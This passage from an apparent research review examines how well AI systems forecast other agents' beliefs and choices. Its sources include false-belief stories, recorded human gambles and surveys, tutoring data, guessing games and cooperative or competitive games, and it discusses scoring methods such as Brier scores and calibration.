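If the auditor counts only which belief each system rates as more likely, both get two out of three right. But on average, A's probabilities are 34 percentage points too low and B's are 28 points too high. A is dismissive, because Sally's annoyance should have raised its answer by 45 points but didn't change it. B treats any hint as nearly conclusive, like the language models that predicted a carton would change Noor's mind. The average squared distance from the justified probability is 0.21 for A and 0.14 for B.

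Comparing answers with the justified probability takes fewer stories than deciding at random whether Sally saw the move and computing an ordinary Brier score, because the random outcomes add noise. Even a perfect reader would have an average Brier score of 0.21 in the window version, since nobody can know where she sat.

The questions need careful wording because a system may confuse "What is the probability that Sally believes the marble is in the box?" with "How sure is Sally?" The answer options should include having no belief about the matter, and their probabilities should add up to 100%.

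Auditors can sometimes read a language model's probabilities for its next word, as Ullman and Trott et al. did, but these numbers are sensitive to details unrelated to belief. Ullman found that an accidental double space changed one of GPT-3.5's answers from popcorn to chocolate. Trott et al. found that language models leaned more towards the original location after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after a sentence about where he looks. People did too, so this may reflect how we use the word "thinks". Either way, each question is worth asking in several wordings.

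Scoring has to include refusals, because leaving them out would inflate the scores of systems that refuse the hardest questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four answers per question, scores a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. For stories about beliefs, an auditor could score a refusal as if the system had given every option equal probability, and report the refusal rate separately.

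The stories should also range from obvious to very uncertain. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence changes too little with difficulty. On the easiest questions in one set, language models were 80.5% confident and right 92% of the time, while on the hardest they were overconfident. A test made only of easy stories could therefore make a system that is overconfident on hard ones look underconfident. Auditors also can't substitute a confidence score from another kind of question. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 language models both false-belief stories and a confidence test, but the confidence test used separate questions. Average confidence on that test was 86% and accuracy was 66%, but these figures don't measure how confident the models were about the characters in the stories.

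A story with explicit percentages is partly an arithmetic test, so a system might answer wrongly about Sally because it can't apply Bayes' rule. The auditor can check this by replacing Sally with a camera that faces the room on 30% of afternoons, and her annoyed look with a light that comes on with the same frequencies. If the system does well on the camera version and badly on the Sally version, the problem is in how it reasons about people.

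### Does answering questions show that a system can adapt?

Riemer and colleagues argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they assume that a language model that can predict another agent can also adapt to it. We make this assumption about people: when someone correctly answers that Sally will look in the basket, we assume they could also use this knowledge, for example by waiting for her next to the basket. Riemer and colleagues call predicting another agent literal theory of mind and adapting to it functional theory of mind. They measure adaptation by regret, which is how much less a player earned than the best possible strategy against that particular partner would have earned.

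Their simplest example is LLaMA-2 70B, which predicted a repetitive opponent almost perfectly but still played rock-paper-scissors about as well as chance. To test whether this happened because the language model didn't have its own prediction available when it chose a move, the researchers gave a newer model, Llama-3 70B, its partner's actual next move and the payoffs. It still earned 0.24 points per round less than the best strategy, while a simple learning program that started with neither piece of information earned only 0.08 less.

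A model can also act well while predicting poorly. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost only 0.07 points per round against partners that always made the same move, but it predicted that move correctly just 64% of the time. These are all older systems, though the 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still discusses the problem as a "knowing-doing gap".

Wagner, Alon and colleagues, in *Mind Your Theory*, add that a system first has to decide whether a situation calls for thinking about someone's mind at all, and how deeply. A system asked where Sally will look doesn't have to make that decision, but a buying agent has to make it unprompted when a supplier stops replying.

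Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction may be enough when an AI system only provides insights and a person makes the decision. But they think functional tests are necessary before a system acts by itself, and the evidence supports this.

The best argument for story questions is that they give every system the same evidence. In live play, what a system learns about its partner depends on its own moves. The buyer who never invested, for example, never found out whether the supplier would. Two systems that face the same partner soon have different histories, and high regret could come from a wrong prediction, too little exploration or a failure to act on a correct prediction. With a story, the researcher can change one fact and see how the answer changes. By doing this, Ullman found that GPT-3.5 ignored the fact that a bag was transparent, and Liao and colleagues traced wrong answers to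 moves that a character hadn't seen.

The DeepSeek result also supports this reply, because the model's game score alone would not have revealed that more than a third of its stated predictions were wrong. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces much of the disagreement about these systems to different definitions of theory of mind, and the disagreement here seems to have the same source. Story questions are a good way to measure what a system predicts when everyone has the same evidence, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether it is ready to act.

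With one extra question, the word game that Rocca and colleagues designed could help test both whether players act on their predictions and whether those predictions are accurate. Before choosing, each player would state the probability that the other will pick each word. If the tailor gives "scalpel" 80% and then picks "fabric", it has failed to act on its prediction. Comparing the tailor's predictions with the surgeon's actual choices over many games would show whether the predictions were accurate.

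## Predictions checked against what people and AI systems actually did

When a test uses recorded behaviour, the right answer is what a real person or AI system did, rather than what a writer decided that a character such as Sally believes. The researcher describes the situation behind each past decision to a system, hides the decision and asks for a prediction. With thousands of decisions, the researcher can measure how large the errors are and which way they tend to go.

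The people in existing records couldn't have reacted to the forecast, and a system that never sees the outcomes can't learn from its errors during the test. The main weakness of using these records is that many are public, so a language model may have been trained on the results.

### Gambles and the assumption that people are rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models from 2024 which of two gambles a person would choose. The 9,831 pairs of gambles came from a public record of human choices, in which at least 15 people had faced each pair.

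A person can choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble pays $6 on average, so someone who maximises expected value always takes it. Many people prefer the certain $5. If 40 out of 100 people take the gamble and a system predicts that all 100 will, it overestimates the share who gamble by 60 percentage points.

A system can also make the opposite error and underestimate risk-taking. Some people prefer a 1% chance of $400 to a certain $5, even though the gamble's expected value is only $4. A system that predicts everyone will take the $5 makes this error. The signed errors from the two problems would partly cancel if an auditor averaged them. To see the bias, the auditor has to compare how often the system predicts the higher-expected-value option with how often people choose it.

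When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that people would choose the option with the higher expected value in about 97% of the problems. Most people chose that option in only about 74% of them. These percentages are calculated from the squared errors that Liu and colleagues published. The researchers also reported correlations with the expected-value rule, which were 0.94 for GPT-4o's predictions and 0.48 for people's choices. The correlations for the other models' predictions were 0.93 for GPT-4-Turbo, 0.80 for Llama-3-70B, 0.76 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for Llama-3-8B. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions about monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

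Expected value still helps predict people's choices. Reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's actual choices from 0.48 to 0.61. The bigger problem was that the predictions were too certain. In a trial of 1,000 problems, the language models gave the same answer every time they reasoned about a given problem, which amounts to a forecast of 0% or 100%. The mean squared difference between GPT-4o's forecasts and the proportions of people who chose each option was 0.16. The published figures imply that a constant forecast of 50% would have had a smaller error, about 0.05, because each option was usually chosen by a substantial share of people.

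The single-choice question may have raised the error, because it allowed only an all-or-nothing answer. But when Liu and colleagues asked directly for the percentage of people who would choose each option, the error fell only to 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for GPT-4-Turbo, still more than twice that of the constant forecast.

People make a similar assumption about each other. In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, participants looked at 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others together is stronger evidence of liking it than choosing it over one. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a mathematical model in which people nearly always choose what they value most, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with the participants'. Liu and colleagues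 also cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral (guided only by expected value) than they are themselves.

So people may well find GPT-4o's predictions sensible even when they are wrong. An auditor who asks people whether the predictions look realistic could miss the bias that the recorded choices reveal. But Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the choices in these gambles, so we don't know whether GPT-4o's bias is larger or smaller than a typical person's.

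### Do newer systems make the same error?

Most later tests look at what language models choose for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave several versions of three pairs of gambles to both 20 models and 360 people in the United States. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the expected-value rule at between 0.86 and 1. Among the leading commercial systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 resembled people most, with a correlation of only 0.42. The researchers had picked gambles on which people depart strongly from the rule, so these figures probably exaggerate the usual difference between people and AI systems.

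A system's own choices would bias its predictions of people only if it used them as a guide to what people do. There is some evidence that a system's choices and predictions are similar. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose for itself, its choices had a correlation of 0.93 with the expected-value rule, almost the same as its predictions of people. No one seems to have repeated that comparison on the newest systems, but their own choices still follow the rule closely. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that most language models tested were almost always risk-neutral. Opus 5 was an exception, because its attitude to risk depended heavily on the subject of the decision.

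The systems' choices also depend on how the gamble is presented. Ge and colleagues sometimes replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payouts, such as 15 payouts of $100 and five of nothing. All the leading commercial systems then chose more like people and followed the rule less closely. The change was large for conversational systems, such as GPT-4.1, and moderate for those trained to reason. A prediction test that uses only stated percentages may therefore overestimate the error in situations where people learn the odds from experience.

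*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found an error in another direction. Researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education and income of real participants and asked them to predict each one's lottery choices. Both models predicted more caution than the participants showed. The errors were larger when the models worked in Chinese, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. Correcting every forecast on the assumption that AI systems overestimate rationality would therefore be a mistake. The size and direction of the bias have to be estimated from a record of the kind of decision being predicted.

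### Averages, distributions and individuals

Suppose a buying agent predicts that its suppliers will ask for an average price increase of 4%. That prediction is correct even if half of them ask for no increase and half ask for 8%. If the agent also predicts that split, it may still be unable to predict which suppliers will ask for 8%. Studies of recorded behaviour differ in whether they test predictions of the average, the distribution, or what each individual does.

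**Averages.** *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions about American political parties with the answers the parties' supporters gave to ten questions from a national election survey. On most questions, respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 7, for example from government to private health insurance. They also said where they thought each party stood, and the researchers asked language models the same question.

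The researchers measured exaggeration with a number γ, defined by

**predicted Republican average = (1 + γ) × actual Republican average − γ × actual Democratic average**

If γ is zero, the prediction is exact. If the real averages are 4.5 and 3.5, a γ of 0.5 puts Republicans at 5.0. Here are the average values, with the prediction each would give in this example:

| Who made the predictions | γ | Predicted Republican average (actual: 4.5) |
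|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 6.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 6.2 |

All six language models exaggerated the difference more than people did, though γ varied widely between questions. They generally placed Republicans too high on the scale and Democrats too low. Part of the gap may not be an error, because the question was about where the *party* stands, and a party's platform can be more extreme than its supporters' views. But that doesn't explain why the models exaggerated more than people, who answered the same question.

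Changing the prompt reduced exaggeration in some systems. Jeoung and colleagues used another index of exaggeration, which was about 18 for the real survey answers and 115 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4's index fell to 27 when the prompt included a warning about stereotyping and to 33 when it included a request for reasons. But the same warning raised Llama 3 8B's index from 11 to 17.

**Distributions.** A system that predicts a party's average answer correctly might still wrongly predict that all its supporters answer alike. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of the full distribution of answers. It combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and the gambles that Liu and colleagues used, and asked 45 language models what share of a group had chosen each option.

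Their score starts from the share of people who would have to switch options to turn the prediction into the real result. Say 80% of people choose A and 20% choose B. An even split of 50–50 puts 30 people in 100 in the wrong place, and a prediction of 95–5 puts 15 there. That halves the error, so it earns 50 points out of 100. An even split earns zero and a perfect prediction earns 100. (The published score divides by a dataset's average error for even splits, because the simple version breaks down when people really are evenly divided.)

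Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.80, and ten of the 45 language models scored worse than they would have by always predicting even splits. In the 80–20 example, predictions of 62–38 and 98–2 would both score 40. The first underestimates how much people agree and the second overestimates it, so an auditor needs to record the direction of the error separately.

Part of the error comes from instruction tuning. To make an assistant, developers take a base language model, trained only to continue text, and train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the tuned versions did worse. For a question with two options,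 the base and tuned versions would do equally well when people split roughly 76–24.

This is probably because such training rewards a single best answer. That helps when a question has one popular answer, but a system that learns to concentrate on one answer will also tend to do so when people are evenly divided. In a statistical analysis that supports this explanation, the researchers attributed a gain of 6.5 points to tuning's direct effect, probably better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.7 points to narrower predictions. However, they read the base versions' probabilities from next-word predictions, while the tuned versions wrote out percentages. This choice probably favoured tuning, because the researchers found that written percentages worked better for tuned systems.

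More reasoning brought no clear benefit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it was allowed to reason, while o4-mini gained about one point from greater effort. The best systems predicted stated opinions better than choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. On questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy theories and what people find funny, they often did worse than a guess that split the answers evenly. On questions where groups differ sharply, predictions were also worse for specific groups than for the whole population. Scores fell by an average of 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are and 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. Stronger systems have since replaced all of those tested, and larger language models scored higher, so 40.80 isn't an estimate of what the best current systems can do.

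**Individuals.** Even a perfect score on that benchmark wouldn't show that a system can tell one person from another, which a tutor needs to do to decide whether a particular student needs a hint. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used recordings of ten students who talked through chemistry problems while working with tutoring software. The software had marked 630 steps as right or wrong. Before each step, GPT-4.1 gave the probability that the student would get it right.

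The students succeeded on about 36% of the steps. When GPT-4.1 was given only the student's last remark, it forecast a 69% chance of success on average, which was 32.5 percentage points too high. When it was also given the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback, its average forecast rose to 83%, which was 46.8 points too high.

GPT-4.1 also could barely tell which steps students would get right. In random pairs of one step that a student got right and one that a student got wrong, it gave the successful step the higher probability about 53% of the time with the shorter context and 57% with the longer one. Guessing would give 50%, and ties count as half. The longer context slightly improved the ranking of the steps but made the probabilities much worse.

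GPT-4.1's signed error was so large and its resolution so low that its Brier score must have been at least 0.34 with the shorter context and 0.45 with the longer one. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, and always forecasting the students' actual success rate would have scored 0.23.

Some of the bias came from asking for a probability. When Borchers and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a yes or no instead, it overestimated success by only 0.057 with the shorter context and 0.198 with the longer one. They suggest that language models overestimate students because they learn from polished expert solutions, which omit beginners' confusion, but the experiment didn't test this. The smaller WizardLM-2 7B also overestimated the students. All the data come from ten people and one subject, so the exact figures may not hold in other classrooms.

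An engineer could remove most of the overestimate by lowering every forecast by the same amount, but the tutor still couldn't use the forecasts to tell which students to help.

### What a guess reveals about the expected opponent

Actions can also reveal people's or AI systems' predictions. In the "guess the number" game, which economists call a beauty contest, every player picks a whole number from 0 to 100. Whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, a Nash equilibrium.

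Dividing a guess by the fraction therefore gives roughly the average that the player expected. A guess of 10 in the two-thirds game suggests that the player expected an average of 15, and so expected opponents to reason several steps ahead. If the real average is 37, the winning number is about 25, and the player overestimated how many steps ahead the others would reason.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five language models play 16 versions of the game taken from published experiments with people. The table shows the average guesses for two versions first played by university students in the 1990s, and the average each guess implies.

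| Player | Guess at half the average | Implied average | Guess at two thirds of the average | Implied average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 25 | 16.2 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 41 | 22.0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 39 | 22.2 | 33 |
| Gemini Flash | 9.2 | 18 | 14.9 | 22 |
| A Llama 4 model | 2.0 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| *Best guess, given the students' real average* | *13.5* | *27* | *24.5* | *37* |

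HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the systems as playing "too smart" and losing because they expect too much logic from people. That fits the two-thirds game, in which all five systems guessed below the winning number. The half game is more mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly right, while GPT-4o's guess of 20.4 was lower than the students' average of 27 but well above the winning number of 13.5. GPT-4o's guess would have been right if the students had averaged about 41, so if anything it underestimated them.

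Comparing a system's guess with the average human guess, as Alekseenko and colleagues emphasise, can't separate these cases, because a guess below the human average may still be too high to win. In a two-thirds game, people at game theory conferences guessed 19 on average, which made the winning number 12.7. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 15.3, below the human average but still too high, and GPT-4o guessed 20.5, so both seem to have underestimated the game theorists.

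The guesses are imperfect evidence of what the systems expected, partly because the prompt told each one that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents. A low guess could reflect an attempt to play a clever student as well as a prediction about other students. A player may also work out the equilibrium and choose 0 without predicting what anyone else will choose. The Llama 4 model either cited the equilibrium or followed the chain of reasoning to zero in 487 of its 800 answers.

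When two players each try to guess two thirds of their average, a guess needn't reveal a prediction about the opponent, because the lower number always wins. For example, if the players choose 30 and 60, the average is 45 and the target is 30. Zero is therefore at least as good as any other number, whatever the opponent chooses. None of the five language models explained this in any of their answers.

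As in the word game with the tailor and the surgeon, it would be better to ask each player for its forecast before it chooses.

The same method can also measure what people expect of AI systems. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a three-player version in which people chose zero 15.3% of the time against language models and 4.2% against other people, apparently because they expected the models to reason further than people would.

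### Which questions will another AI system get right?

When an AI system hands work to another, it has to predict how well the other can do it. These predictions are easy to check, because a researcher can collect thousands of marked answers. Recent evidence suggests that a system has little special knowledge of its own limits, so asking the one that will do the work may not make the prediction much better.

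Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on records of which exam questions each had answered correctly. The models then predicted success on new questions without seeing the answers. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen did about equally well, at 78.2%. When the researchers showed them the answers, Qwen predicted both its own and Llama's successes better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

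Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so a baseline that always predicts success would be right about as often. This weakens the first result, because the finding that neither had an advantage could partly mean that neither learned much about individual questions.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve particular problems, then looked at cases in which two models disagreed. If models know their own abilities, then when Claude reports that it can solve a problem and Gemini reports that it can't, Claude should do better on that problem. Across six sets of questions, the model that reported it could solve the problem did better barely more often than chance, and even this small advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences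 in overall ability.

The systems mostly agreed about which factual questions looked hard, but differed in how hard a question had to look before they answered "no". A more confident system may therefore just have a lower threshold for answering "yes". Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but there the reasoning systems tried to solve the problem before answering the question about their confidence. That may be useful in practice, but it means attempting the problem before deciding who should solve it.

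These results measure success on particular questions and don't rule out other kinds of self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting cite earlier work in which specially trained language models predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers could.

If confidence mostly reflects a shared sense of difficulty plus some noise from each system, averaging the judgements of several systems should remove part of the noise. The averaged judgement of whether Claude can answer a question might then be more accurate than Claude's own. But averaging can't remove an error that all the systems share. Moran and Whiting found that the shared sense of difficulty was a poor guide to performance on questions where the systems gave different answers about their ability.

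A record of past results is more reliable. Xiao and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3 8B, on graded answers from eight language models and had it predict whether new answers were correct. The table compares Qwen3 8B with two other predictors of whether Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly. Gemma was correct 78.8% of the time.

| Predictor of Gemma's success | Correct predictions | Average calibration error |
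|---|---|---|
| Untrained confidence score | 78.9% | 0.197 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on Gemma's record only | 79.6% | 0.037 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on eight systems' records | 83.6% | 0.029 |

Training on Gemma's record alone greatly improved calibration but hardly improved accuracy over always predicting success. Adding the records of other systems improved both accuracy and calibration. The predictor also saw the name of the system that had answered, so it may have learned something about the systems' reputations. Experiments that change only the name can test this.

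When an agent delegates, accurately estimating the other system's chance of success can matter as much as choosing the right system. Suppose a buying agent can pass a customs question to an assistant. A correct answer saves $100 and a wrong one costs $400, so delegating pays only if the chance of a correct answer is above 80%. At 90%, the agent gains an average of $50 per question. If it believes the chance is 90% when it is really 70%, it loses an average of $50 per question and has no reason to stop delegating until it looks at the results. This error differs from overconfidence about the agent's own tasks, although both can lead it to give a question to the wrong system.

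If one assistant reports that it can answer and another reports that it can't, the agent shouldn't give the difference much weight. It would do better to look up how often each has answered customs questions correctly. Where possible, it should also have a capable system check the answer before using it, since seeing the answers helped Qwen judge Llama.

Records from one kind of work may not carry over to another. Xiao and colleagues' predictor did well on language models it had never seen, but less well on a new set of questions. They had to readjust it with 5% of the new data, or roughly 700 marked answers, to make it as well calibrated as a predictor trained on the new set. A buying agent with a good record of an assistant's customs work would therefore need a fresh sample of contract work before trusting the assistant with contracts.

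## Games in which the other player's rule or secret is known

A record of past behaviour shows what someone did, but not how likely they were to do it. If a supplier walks out of a negotiation, forecasts that gave this a 30% or a 40% chance may both have been sensible. When an AI system plays a game against a program, researchers can look up the exact probability of the program's next move, or the information hidden from the system. They can then compare this with the system's estimate, whether or not the system wins.

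As in the stories about Sally, comparing forecasts with the true probability takes far less data than comparing them with outcomes. Suppose the true probability of a walk-out is 30%, and one forecaster always says 30% and another 40%. With outcomes alone, the better forecaster's expected lead in Brier score reaches two standard errors only after about 340 rounds. A researcher who knows the true probability can see the other forecaster's error in one round. Researchers can also calculate how well a perfectly informed player would do against a known opponent, which helps them tell a weak player from a hard game.

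### Cooks who expect a copy of themselves

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) is an early example, though it measured team scores more than beliefs. It used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each onion soup they serve. Developers often train game-playing agents through self-play, in which agents play with copies of themselves and so learn to expect partners that play as they do.

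Assuming that the other player will play perfectly does little harm in a competitive game, because an opponent's mistakes usually help the agent. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent makes the move that should earn it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent makes the move that would earn both players 8 points if the partner also played perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the lowest score available.

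To test this, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens. For each kitchen they trained one program to imitate half of the recordings and another to imitate the other half. A new agent practiced with the first program, and the second stood in for a person in the tests.

An agent might score low with this stand-in only because the stand-in cooked badly. Because the stand-in was a program, the researchers could check this by training another agent with it to estimate the best score possible with that partner. Self-play agents scored far below that estimate and struggled even to match an agent that simply imitated people. The agent that had trained with the first imitator came closer to the estimate.

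The researchers then paired 60 people with the agents. The agent that had practised with an imitator scored significantly higher than the self-play agents (p = 0.01). It led clearly in three kitchens and roughly tied in the other two. This result is fairly fragile because it depends on leaving out games in which people seemed more interested in obstructing the agent than in cooking. With those games included, the lead fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

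Carroll and colleagues also checked the agents' implied predictions. A self-play agent plays as if its partner will do what it would do, so they treated each agent's play as a forecast of the person's next move. Self-play agents forecast badly and were often almost certain of the wrong move. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, they expected their partner to go round in one direction and kept bumping into human partners until the humans gave way. The scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero for something that happens, so the researchers had to raise every such forecast to 0.1%, about a tenth of the lowest probability that the imitators gave to any move people made.

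The agents may have failed because they had trained in too narrow a range of situations, rather than because they had a wrong model of people. The imitators were more erratic than self-play partners, so an agent that trained with one also met more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but *OvercookedV2* (2025) gives it some support. In two of the original kitchens, self-play agents that scored around 200 with their own copies often failed with each other, sometimes delivering no soup. When training covered more situations, every pair worked well together, although none of the agents had learned anything about people. All of these partners were AI agents, so we don't know whether the wider training would have been enough with a person.

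It wasn't enough in some harder kitchens. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compared the same methods with coding agents, which are language models that can write and run code. Each agent had to write a program that would cooperate with unfamiliar partners, but could practise only with copies of that program. The table gives average scores, which can be negative, in two kitchens. In *Test-time Simple*, partners have to settle on a convention while they play.

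| Player | *Demo Cook Simple*: own copy | Separate partner | *Test-time Simple*: own copy | Separate partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 | 36 | 145 | −81 |
| Self-play, more situations | 170 | 112 | 161 | −55 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 | 161 | 155 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 | 174 | 172 |

A "separate partner" here comes from another run of the same method, so two programs written by GPT-6 Astra might work well together because they share its tendencies. Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by different language models were also compatible. But a good team score doesn't show that either program could accurately predict the other, and the comparison includes no forecasts.

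A programmed partner is particularly useful for finding possibilities that an agent's training left out. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, added a kitchen where players can make onion or tomato soup, and onion soup is quicker. They wrote a partner that keeps putting tomatoes in the pot. Agents trained with varied groups of self-play partners averaged only 15.6 to 23.3 points with it, depending on the method. In one such group, every practice partner had learned to make only onion soup, so the agent ignored the tomatoes and spoiled the soup by adding onions. An agent whose practice partners had randomly chosen preferences averaged 277.9 points. The failure resembles that of the Bayesian buyer who never considered that a supplier might walk out 60% of the time.

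### From history to payoff in hide-and-seek

Xie and colleagues designed a hide-and-seek game that allows a direct check of forecasts. In each of 50 rounds, two players simultaneously choose one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's scoring is the reverse.

The main opponents are programs that reason about the other player to a set depth. A depth-0 opponent estimates how likely the other player is to choose each place. A depth-1 opponent assumes that the other player reasons at depth 0, works out what that player now expects, and plans around it. A depth-2 opponent also considers that the other player may be reasoning at depth 1. In every round, the researchers can look up where the opponent expects the language model to go and how likely the opponent is to choose each place.

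They break a decision into a chain:

1. The language model sees the history of moves and payoffs.
2. From this it forecasts the opponent's next move.
3. It works out the best response. A seeker should go to the place the opponent is more likely to choose, and a hider to the other one.
4. It moves, the opponent moves, and the result becomes part of the history.

A system can go wrong at any of these steps, and its payoff alone isn't enough to identify which one. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on past matches labelled with the best reply to the opponent's actual next move. Against a depth-2 opponent, one version of this training raised its average score per match from −13.5 points to +2.3 as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider, which means it went from winning about 36% of rounds to about half. A player who tosses a coin also wins half the rounds against any opponent, so Qwen may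 mostly have become harder to exploit.

The model's forecasts remained poor after training. Xie and colleagues tested a version trained in a slightly different format, whose payoffs had also improved in both roles. On six recorded matches, the mean squared difference between its forecasts and the opponent's true probabilities was 0.131, which was better than the 0.168 before training but worse than the 0.052 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%. The typical error was about 36 percentage points for the trained model and 23 for the constant forecast. The mean squared differences are lower than Brier scores would be because they exclude the luck in the opponent's actual moves. Within a match, the forecasts tended to move in the wrong direction. The exact size of the error is uncertain because six matches are a small sample and the researchers took the forecasts from next-word probabilities.

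A model can fail to choose the best response to its own forecast, even when the forecast is right. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes had to write down its prediction and then the best move. The move it named fitted its prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider but only 394 as seeker, as if it were usually trying to avoid the opponent in both roles.

Making the steps consistent doesn't make the forecast accurate. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the language model for accurate probabilities and for moves that followed from them. Each part of its answer then agreed with the part before it more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts had an error of 0.117, compared with 0.078 for always forecasting 50%. An auditor who checked only whether the stated reasoning was consistent would have missed this problem.

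Training on the opponent's true probabilities worked much better, as long as the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings. The error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the 0.059 from a constant prediction. On a new set of matches, removing that information from the prompt raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. After further training with the information missing half the time, the error without it fell to 0.034, but the result against depth-2 opponents was still not clearly better than a constant prediction.

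GPT-5.4 had a similar difficulty. On 54 decisions from six recorded matches, Xie and colleagues gave it a figure for where the opponent expected the other player to go, then asked it for a forecast and a move. It chose the best move 66.7% of the time when the figure was its own earlier estimate and 96.3% of the time when the figure was correct. Its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015. Figures taken from other matches led to worse choices than the correct ones, so GPT-5.4 was using the figure's content and not just responding to its presence. Using the figure doesn't require deep reasoning, because a hider that expects the seeker in one place will usually choose the other.

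Working out what the opponent expected was harder. In a separate set of 24 matches, GPT-5.4 had to estimate this from the history alone at 216 points. Its mean squared error was 0.02717, more than twice the 0.01258 it would have scored by always answering 50%. That constant is hard to beat because the opponents' expectations were rarely far from 50%. But the histories contained useful information. A predictor trained for this game forecast the opponents' moves from them with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4, which had no such training.

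Asking for a forecast can also change how a system plays. When GPT-5.4 had to write down the opponent's strategy, the opponent's likely next move and the best reply before moving, its payoff as hider against a depth-2 opponent rose by 9 points per match. A similar format lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 27 to 32 points per match against an opponent that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one. An auditor should therefore run some matches without asking for forecasts, to check whether the questions affect the behaviour under test.

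### Inferring an agent model from the moves alone

Another way around this problem is to look for a simple program that predicts the player's moves, without asking the player for anything. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues did this with rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026). They used records of 411 people who had played 300-round games against 15 bots with known rules, and they had four language models play the same bots. Seven of the bots follow a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the other player's last move. The rest look for patterns in the other player's moves and try to exploit them.

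The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and revises programs, to find short programs that predicted each player well. The programs for both people and language models all contained a forecast of the bot's next move, but they differed in how much of the bot's behaviour they tracked:

- The programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B only counted how often the bot had played each move.
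- Those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash counted how often each move followed each other move.
- The one for GPT 5.1 kept a still larger table of past sequences.

Suppose a bot usually cycles through rock, paper and scissors. A forecast based only on how often the bot plays each move gives each one about one chance in three and has no resolution. Recording which move follows which soon shows that paper tends to come after rock.

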